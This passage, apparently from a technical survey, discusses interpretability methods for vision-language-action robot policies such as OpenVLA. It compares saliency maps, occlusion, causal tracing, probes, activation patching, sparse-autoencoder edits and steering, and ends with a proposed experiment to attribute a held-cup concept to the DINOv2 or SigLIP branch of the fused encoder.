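With integrated gradients, the two branches' totals should add up to the difference between $y$ for the actual features and $y$ for the average ones. A large discrepancy suggests an error or too few steps along the path. If each map has its own colour scale, a branch with a total of 0.1 can look as important as one with a total of 5.

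Adding the maps together can hide a region that both branches use. Take a grid of four patches, with the gripper and the cup in the top row and the plate and the table below. The numbers are invented:

$$R^D = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^D + R^S = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cup disappears from the sum, although it has the largest value in SigLIP's map and the second largest in DINOv2's. This could happen if $y$ is the downward movement and SigLIP's features for the cup increase $y$, while DINOv2's decrease it because they indicate that the gripper is already low enough.

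The totals can mislead in the same way. The signed totals are 2 for DINOv2 and 6 for SigLIP, but using absolute values they are 8 and 6, so it is best to report both. Cancellation can also occur within a branch, because each patch's value is already a sum over more than a thousand channels.

These maps place relevance on patch tokens, which can contain information from other parts of the image. To find the relevant pixels, the researcher has to trace relevance back through each encoder separately. *ALign Once to Explain* shows that tracing this far back is feasible, at least with a single encoder, by following relevance from a word produced by a language model back into a modified SigLIP 2 encoder.

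The same paper compares several methods on the original encoders. One is AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, which starts with the output and works backward, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. In the test, four photos of different classes form a 2 by 2 grid, and the score is the percentage of positive relevance that falls within the photo of the class being explained. An evenly spread map would score 25.

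| Encoder | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, base | 54.4 | 38.8 |
| SigLIP 2, So400m | 48.8 | – |
| DINOv3, base | 62.0 | 36.2 |
| DINOv3, large | 64.7 | 38.4 |

AttnLRP locates the right photo better than integrated gradients in both families, but it gives DINOv3 higher scores, while integrated gradients scores the two base models similarly. If OpenVLA's SigLIP map looks more scattered than its DINOv2 map, the saliency method may be partly responsible. LeGrad and CheferCAM scored between 31 and 40 on DINOv3 and have no results for SigLIP 2. The paper attributes the missing results in its table to heavy computation or missing implementations.

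*ALign Once to Explain* promotes its own retrained encoders, which have built-in maps and score about 78 to 83, but putting them into OpenVLA would change the policy being explained. In the paper's user study, people preferred integrated gradients to AttnLRP for DINOv3, even though integrated gradients was much worse at locating the right photo, so choosing a method by how its maps look can be misleading.

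### Testing maps by intervention

A saliency map is a prediction about what would happen if part of the image changed. *STAR* (2026) shows that attention can be a poor predictor of this. Its method changes a policy's hidden states while the robot is running. The attention maps from three late layers and the share of attention on the task's object were much the same with and without the change.

*VLA-Trace* compares attention with the effect of hiding parts of the image. In OpenVLA, the patch with the most attention lay on the robot or a task object 96% of the time, compared with 63% in π0.5. But replacing the target object with background lowered average success by 47.75 points in OpenVLA and by 76.45 in π0.5. Hiding the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's success even more, by 69.42 points. An attention map that highlighted both the robot and the object wouldn't have shown that hiding the robot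 had the larger effect. Some of that loss may occur because the policy never saw images with an invisible arm in training.

A saliency map should also change when the task changes. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods gave similar explanations for different stages of a navigation instruction. For the held cup, the researcher can compare the maps for "lift the cup" and "let go of the cup" on the same frame. If the action changes but the map stays the same, the map is missing something that affects the action.

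Zhang and colleagues build an occlusion map directly from changes in the action. They blur random sets of patches, run the policy on each version of the image, and score each patch by the average squared change in the action across the masks that covered it. They chose to use 100 masks. The paper describes their setting of 0.3 as the masking ratio in one place and as the probability of keeping a patch in another. Computing one map takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary action.

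This method gives even irrelevant patches a nonzero score. Suppose only the cup's patch matters, hiding it changes the action by 10, and each mask hides 30% of the patches. The cup scores 10, but every other patch scores 3, because the cup is also hidden in 30% of the masks that hide that patch. Subtracting the average change over all masks, which is also 3, leaves 7 for the cup and 0 for the rest.

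Zhang and colleagues then altered the background in three ways and measured how closely changes in the map followed changes in the action. The correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for their method, and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention. This test favours their method, which calculates the map from changes in the action. In a separate test, success was lower on tasks where more of the most important patches were background, with a correlation of −0.77. That was the strongest result from five cut-offs. The tasks also included both familiar and unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliarity may have caused both the lower success and the focus on background. All these experiments used π0.5, which has one encoder.

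The change in a single action may also be the wrong measure of an input's importance. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) removes the input blocks that each method ranks highest, reruns the whole task from the same starting state, and records how much success drops. Rankings based on complete attempts predicted this drop better than rankings based on the immediate change in action.

A reasonable way to test each of OpenVLA's two maps on recorded frames is to hide the 26 patches with the largest absolute values, about 10% of the grid, in the corresponding encoder's copy of the image. The action should change more than when the researcher hides 26 random patches in a similar arrangement. Hiding the same high-value patches in the other encoder's copy tests whether the map is specific to its encoder.

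Hiding the patches in both copies of the image at once is also worthwhile. In the four-patch example, hiding the cup from both encoders might leave the action unchanged because the two effects cancel. A standard occlusion map would then miss the cup too.

### Causal tracing of vision encoders

Causal tracing works in the opposite direction from occlusion. It starts with a damaged image and restores one piece of the network's normal activity to see how much of the output comes back. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, apply it to vision encoders. With CLIP, they record the match between an image and a phrase, add noise to the image, and record the lower match. They then repeat the noisy run with the token for patch $t$ at layer $l$ replaced by its value from the clean run. The share of the loss that this recovers is

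$$\Gamma_{l,t} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the match falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and restoring one token raises it to 0.25, then $\Gamma$ is 0.5.

The researchers compared $\Gamma$ with how much each patch overlapped the box around the object described by the phrase. Over 100 samples, the correlation was only 0.062, and it was low in every layer. For six larger vision-language models, including LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.09, whether the researchers damaged the image with noise or blur. Several tokens with a large effect lay entirely outside the object's box.

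The overlap measure makes individual results look worse than they are. It divides the area that patch and box share by the total area they cover, so a small patch can never score highly against a large box. One example token in the paper has a $\Gamma$ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049. On a grid of 256 patches, a patch wholly inside a box covering 8% of the image has this same overlap. If the correlation pools patches from different images, differences in box size will also weaken it. The percentage of each patch inside the box would be a better measure.

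Restoring one token at a time can also miss an object whose information is spread over many patches. Kumar S and colleagues suggest that the models rely on such distributed information. They leave SigLIP-based encoders to future work, although DeepSeek-VL contains SigLIP. They tested SmolVLM only once, and none of the models controlled a robot. Their results also don't distinguish between the branches of a fused encoder.

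The method would suit a fused policy if the researcher restored groups of tokens and measured the action instead of the match. For the held cup, one could blur both copies of the frame, then restore the clean tokens for the cup and fingers in the DINOv2 branch alone, in the SigLIP branch alone, and in both together. If restoring DINOv2's tokens reversed 20% of the change in action, SigLIP's 30%, and both 90%, the action would depend mainly on the combination, which two separate maps can't show. This works only for frames where blurring clearly changes the action. Otherwise, the denominator of $\Gamma$ is close to zero and the percentages are meaningless.

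## Tracing a visual concept through the language model to the robot's action

A policy can represent a concept without acting on it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports tests of five VLAs with several types of instruction, including the correct one, an empty one and one with the wrong object. Linear probes on the policies' late layers distinguished the types with over 99% accuracy, yet on many tasks the robots behaved much the same whatever the instruction.

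The same could happen with a held cup. Suppose that closing the gripper around the cup changes SigLIP's features by $\delta$. A probe with weights $w$ registers a change of $w\cdot\delta$, while the action changes by roughly

$$k\cdot(M\delta)$$

Here $M$ describes how the projector's output responds to small changes in SigLIP's features, and $k$ describes how the action responds to small changes in that output. A small change $\delta$ in the features leaves the action the same if the projector removes it ($M\delta = 0$) or if the language model doesn't respond to the projected change ($k$ is orthogonal to $M\delta$). None of the projector's layers is narrower than its 2176-dimensional input, so its architecture doesn't force it to discard any changes, but training may have led it to do so.

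To show that a concept in one branch of the fused encoder affects behaviour, a researcher needs three results: a probe can still decode the concept after the projector, a probe can decode it in later layers of the language model, and changing it changes the robot's action. Only the third is evidence that the policy uses the concept. If the action doesn't change, the probes help locate where the concept was lost.

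### The route from the image to the action

OpenVLA's language model uses causal attention, and the image tokens come before the instruction. The image tokens therefore contain no information about the instruction in any layer, so a probe on them gives the same score for "lift the cup" and "let go of the cup". Only the action tokens and the prompt tokens after the image can combine information from both.

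*VLA-Trace* tested these routes by blocking attention between groups of tokens in all layers. The success rates below are averages over the four LIBERO suites, with 200 episodes per suite:

| Blocked attention | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Between image and text, while the model reads its input | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| From action tokens to text | 0.0% | 83.1% |
| From action tokens to the image | 23.4% | 1.0% |

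OpenVLA still succeeded in 23.4% of episodes when its action tokens couldn't attend to the image. Some visual information probably reached the action tokens through the prompt tokens, since success fell to zero when that route was blocked too. In π0.5, by contrast, the actions depend almost entirely on direct attention to the image.

OpenVLA lost 0.4 points when the researchers blocked only a newline token, so blocking attention isn't harmful in itself. But as with masking a branch, some of the damage may come from spoofing, so the zeros probably overstate how much normal behaviour depends on each route.

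A probe for the held cup on OpenVLA's image tokens may fail in late layers only because the information has moved to other tokens, so the prompt tokens need a probe as well.

### What probes find in OpenVLA's language model

*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) comes closest to the held-cup question. The paper trains probes on 33 sets of activations from OpenVLA's language model. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so one of the 33 is presumably the input to the first layer, which for image tokens is the projector's output. One probe predicts 224 true-or-false statements about objects, such as whether one object is on or behind another. The other predicts 12 statements about the action, including whether the robot has grasped a given object. Most of these statements are false at any moment, so a probe that always answers "false" could be highly accurate. The accuracy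 for "grasped" alone, on frames with and without a grasp, would be more informative.

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for information about what happens next. Let $e_t$ be the average visual embedding at step $t$ and $a_t$ the average activation of the tokens at one of four language-model layers. A linear probe had to predict the coming change in the embedding:

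$$a_t \;\mapsto\; e_{t+K}-e_t$$

The best probes explained 9–18% of the variation one step ahead and 52–67% thirty steps ahead, depending on the LIBERO suite. They always did better than probes that received only $e_t$. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, meaning knowledge of how states follow one another.

Probes on the activations could outperform the embedding baseline even if the activations contain no knowledge of the future. Averaging the embeddings discards most information about where things are, but the language model processes the individual patches before the averaging, so its averaged activations can preserve some of that information. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because in 12 of the 16 settings the best probe received the embeddings as well as the activations. An early OpenVLA checkpoint had a smaller and less consistent advantage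 over its baseline, which suggests that training contributes to the advantage. A language model with random weights would test this more directly.

Molinari and colleagues propose using a sparse autoencoder to explain the predicted changes. They describe OpenVLA's embeddings as CLIP embeddings, but OpenVLA has no CLIP encoder, so an existing CLIP dictionary wouldn't fit its embeddings.

A third use of probes is to warn of failure. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks, 20 times each, with and without a black rectangle over part of the image. The rectangle lowered the success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe on activations from layer 16 to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed episodes, its AUC was 0.972. When they moved the camera image around instead, the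 same probe's AUC was only 0.689.

The 0.972 is probably too high, because the training and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. It may also partly reflect how much time had passed in each episode. If an episode failed without a drop, a wrong object or a stall, Mahato and Ren counted its end as the moment of failure, so a simple step counter might identify many of the steps before it. A baseline with only the step number would show how much the activations add. In normal episodes with a clear image, the probe still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode.

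Mahato and Ren didn't change any activations, so the result can't show that the policy uses what the probe detects.

### OpenVLA compared with π0.5

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) has two versions that differ on how well linear probes work on OpenVLA. In the abstract on the ICML website, Buurmeijer and colleagues write that features relevant to actions are "poorly linearly separable" in OpenVLA but accurately readable in π0.5. In a longer and apparently later version, which covers four policies and three datasets, they find linearly readable information in OpenVLA too, with π0.5 highest on average on two of the datasets. Robot states were generally easier to read than actions.

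The milder claim seems safer because the probes use the average over all tokens, which can hide a concept present in only a few.

OpenVLA's fused encoder may not explain why it scores lower than π0.5, because π0.5 also has a different language model, different training data, more camera views and a separate network that generates continuous movements. The other two policies, π0 and π0-FAST, don't help settle this because neither has a fused encoder. A fairer comparison would use the two policies that OpenVLA's developers trained on the same robot data, one with both encoders and one with SigLIP alone.

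### Replacing activations during a task

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports the largest set of interventions, with over 420,000 rollouts. The researchers tested π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, and used ACT, a small policy without language input, as a control. In the main experiment, they recorded a policy's activations while it completed task A. They then ran the same policy on task B in another scene and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every step.

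To see which task the robot followed, they compared its movement at each step with its movement in the two original runs and left out steps where the difference was small. The movement was closer to task A in 99.6% of the remaining steps for π0.5, 99.8% for X-VLA and 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, but only 57.0% for GR00T and 52.1% for SmolVLA. The X-VLA figure covers only 40% of its steps, because the other 60% were left out. Random changes of the same size had no more effect than chance.

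On a real arm controlled by π0.5, injected activations made the robot switch to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The researchers then moved the object 10–15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, even when there was nothing to grasp.

These results show that the replaced activations determine the movement, but they don't isolate the effect of a visual concept. In π0.5, the researchers overwrote late layers of the part that generates actions, where the activations are already close to a finished movement. This replaced everything in those activations at once, including any information about the object, the goal and the arm.

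The researchers also conclude that vision dominates the choice of action. For π0.5, they deleted the instruction and restored activations from a run of the same task. Success rose from 6–62% to 70–80%, depending on the suite. But the recorded run had the correct instruction, so the restored activations could contain the goal in language as well as the scene. In OpenVLA-OFT, the same kind of test did more harm than good on two of three suites:

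| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 98.8% | 99.2% | 92.4% |
| No instruction | 12.0% | 96.0% | 58.0% |
| No instruction, restored activations | 14.1% | 14.6% | 14.4% |

The second row is better evidence for the role of vision. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed nearly all object tasks, where the scene shows what to do, but few of the goal tasks, where it doesn't. The effect varies by policy, though, and SmolVLA completed none of the object tasks without an instruction.

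*VLA-Trace* offers similar evidence for π0.5 and OpenVLA. Replacing the object's name in an instruction often failed to redirect the robot. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan" lowered success from 75% to 30%, while other replacements had little effect. The lower success rate doesn't show that the robot reached for the frypan, because a policy disrupted by the new wording would also fail more often.

### Editing single dictionary entries

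A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows a narrower intervention because a researcher can change one dictionary entry and leave the others alone. In OpenVLA, however, replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction can itself cause tasks to fail. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* reports that this replacement at layer 16 reduced success from 68.0% to zero, even though the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance. At layer 31, close to the output, success was 34.8%. OpenVLA's actions are discrete bins, so a small reconstruction error can select the wrong one, and the errors accumulate over a task. π0.5 stayed above 95% with the same kind of replacement.

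The researchers avoided this problem by adding only the change to the real activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \text{Dec}(z') - \text{Dec}(z)$$

$z$ contains the original strengths of the entries, $z'$ contains the edited strengths, and Dec turns strengths back into an activation. The edit doesn't change the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

They looked for turning points in the gripper's path, such as the moment before a grasp, and chose entries whose activity rose or fell there. Setting one such entry to zero in OpenVLA's layer 31 lowered success by 19.2 points on average. Zeroing entries that were simply very active during the task lowered it by 4.5 points, and zeroing random ones didn't lower it.

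That is good evidence that some entries matter, but weaker evidence that they represent a specific concept. Entries selected from one task harmed other tasks about as much, so many of them may support movement in general. The selection also depends only on the gripper's path. If a cup slips out of the gripper while the arm moves as planned, the selection misses it because the path has no turning point there.

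Editing an entry can also change how a robot completes a task. In the part of π0.5 that generates actions, amplifying one entry by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task, and amplifying another made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher in a second task. All trials succeeded. The first entry came from the random sample, which illustrates that a useful steering effect doesn't explain what an entry represents.

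The same paper describes related work by Swann and colleagues (2026), who selected SAE entries in π0.5 from activation statistics and labelled them by comparing their activity with videos of the robot. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, these entries could steer which object a real robot chose when the instruction was empty. This result makes a visual origin more plausible, because the instruction couldn't have supplied the object's name.

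### Steering along a direction

Researchers can also steer a policy without a sparse autoencoder. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the feed-forward network in each language-model layer. Its output is a sum of fixed vectors $w_i$ with strengths $f_i$ that depend on the input:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

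The researchers labeled each vector with the words it makes the model more likely to output, grouped vectors with similar words, and set the vectors in a group to a fixed strength. In OpenVLA, the gripper moved 27.73% more on average with groups for "fast" than with groups for "slow". A group for "up" had a much larger effect in late layers than in early ones. The effect sizes for speed ranged from about −0.09 to 1.42, so the method seems to work much better with some settings than with others.

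These directions are found by starting from words, and they concern movement. For a concept like "cup", the same method could find neurons that respond to the word in the instruction but hardly at all to the object in the image. Testing the neurons on frames with and without a cup, under the same instruction, would show whether they respond to the object or only to the word.

Buurmeijer and colleagues steer with a probe instead. If the probe predicts a value $\hat\xi$ below the desired minimum $\xi_{\min}$, they add the smallest change that corrects it:

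$$u = (\xi_{\min}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

After this change, the probe's prediction is exactly $\xi_{\min}$ for any weights $W$, even if the probe learned nothing useful. The prediction therefore can't show whether the change worked, and the evidence has to come from later layers or the robot. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the method on π0.5 in simulation and on a real robot, where it kept the behaviour within the desired limits more often and retained task performance.

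For a robot, whether it holds the cup now may matter less than whether it will still hold it after the next movement. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, let the probe's weights depend on the planned movement $\mathbf{u}$:

$$\psi(F_{\mathbf{u}}(x)) = \lambda(x)\cdot\gamma_\psi(\mathbf{u})$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the policy's internal representation in the physical state $x$, $F_{\mathbf{u}}(x)$ is the state after the movement, and $\psi$ is the quantity to predict, such as the distance between cup and gripper. They prove that for a broad class of physical systems, some representation satisfies this equation to any desired accuracy, but a trained policy may have a representation that does not. In their tests on OpenVLA-OFT, linear probing and steering were competitive with more flexible nonlinear methods.

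### Which encoder the concept came from

None of these studies can assign a concept to SigLIP or DINOv2. Where the policy has both encoders, the researchers read or changed activations after the projector had mixed them:

| Study | Policies with a fused encoder | What the researchers read or changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* | OpenVLA | Activations throughout the language model |
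| Molinari and colleagues | OpenVLA | Averaged activations in layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 |
| Mahato and Ren | OpenVLA | Feed-forward activations in layers 8, 10 and 16 |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | OpenVLA | Averages over all tokens in the language model |
| Jeong and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | A representation of image and instruction together |
| *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | OpenVLA-OFT | Language-model activations and SAE entries |
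| *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* | OpenVLA | SAE entries in layer 31 |
| Häon and colleagues | OpenVLA | Feed-forward neurons in the language model |
| *VLA-Trace* | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT | Attention to mixed image tokens; whole images and instructions |

Even the embedding baseline by Molinari and colleagues seems to come from after the mixing. They calculate cosine similarities between embeddings and language-model activations, so both must have 4096 entries, which is the size of the projector's output but not of either encoder's.

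*VLA-Trace* also compared the language model's internal representations before and after robot training. In OpenVLA, the image representations changed more than the text representations. This comparison also uses mixed tokens, so the change could come from either encoder, the projector or the language model.

### Changing one branch and following the effect

An experiment that separates the encoders has to begin before the projector. The following design is a proposal, built on the one-branch swap from the discussion of masking. It uses a fine-tuned OpenVLA policy in a simulator:

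1. Render pairs of frames with the same arm pose, one with the cup between the fingers and one with the cup just behind them.
2. On other scenes, train held-cup probes for each branch, the projector's output, and the image and prompt tokens in several language-model layers, with the usual probe controls.
3. Run the policy on all four combinations: both encoders receive the held cup, only DINOv2 does, only SigLIP does, or neither does.
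4. Record every probe's score and the action, for example the expected upward movement.

Let $q(D,S)$ be a probe's score or the movement, where $D$ and $S$ are 1 if that encoder's image shows the held cup and 0 otherwise. DINOv2's share of the effect is

$$A_D = \frac{[q(1,1)-q(0,1)]+[q(1,0)-q(0,0)]}{2\,[q(1,1)-q(0,0)]}$$

and SigLIP's share is $1-A_D$. This is the Shapley share from the masking experiments, divided by the total effect, so the same measure works for a probe score and for millimetres of movement. It is only meaningful if the total effect is clearly different from zero.

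In this invented example, each row is rescaled so that the value is 0 when neither encoder receives the held cup and 1 when both do:

| Measured quantity | Only DINOv2 | Only SigLIP | DINOv2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the projector's output | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Probe on prompt tokens, layer 16 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Upward movement | 0.1 | 0.7 | 20% |

The probe in layer 16 responds strongly only when both images show the held cup, but the robot still makes most of the upward movement when only SigLIP's image shows it. So the movement can't depend on this probe's signal alone, and the policy probably uses something else in SigLIP's features, such as the cup's position.

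Even if a probe and the action change together, both may follow a third feature. To test this, the researcher changes DINOv2's image from held to not held, which lowers a later probe's score from $z_{\text{old}}$ to $z_{\text{new}}$, and then restores only that score:

$$h' = h + (z_{\text{old}}-z_{\text{new}})\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

$h$ is the activation after the image change, and $w$ contains the probe's weights. If the original action mostly returns, and a random change of the same size doesn't bring it back, the effect of DINOv2's image probably passes through this direction. If the action doesn't return, the researcher should also try the difference between the average activations for holding and not holding, because the weights that best detect a concept may not point in the direction the policy uses.

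Testing whether the effect matters for the task requires rollouts, again with the simulator rendering each pose twice. The two scenes diverge as the arm moves, so the swap should be short, perhaps the first ten steps after the gripper closes. The outcomes to record are whether the robot lifts, whether it reopens the gripper and whether it completes the task. The reverse case would also be useful, with the cup actually behind the fingers and one encoder receiving an image of a held cup. If the robot then lifts an empty gripper, it is acting on that encoder's image. Changing the colour of the table in one copy serves as a control and should have little effect.

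| Probe after the projector | Later probes | Action | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | No change | The projector has dropped the concept, or it is no longer linearly readable |
| Changes | No change | No change | The language model doesn't pass it on, or it has moved to tokens without a probe |
| Changes | Changes | No change | The concept is readable, but this branch's copy isn't needed here |
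| Changes | Changes | Changes | The policy may use the concept, which the restoration test can check |
| No change | No change | Changes | The policy uses something that the probes miss |

The third row doesn't justify calling the concept unused, because the other branch may carry a duplicate.
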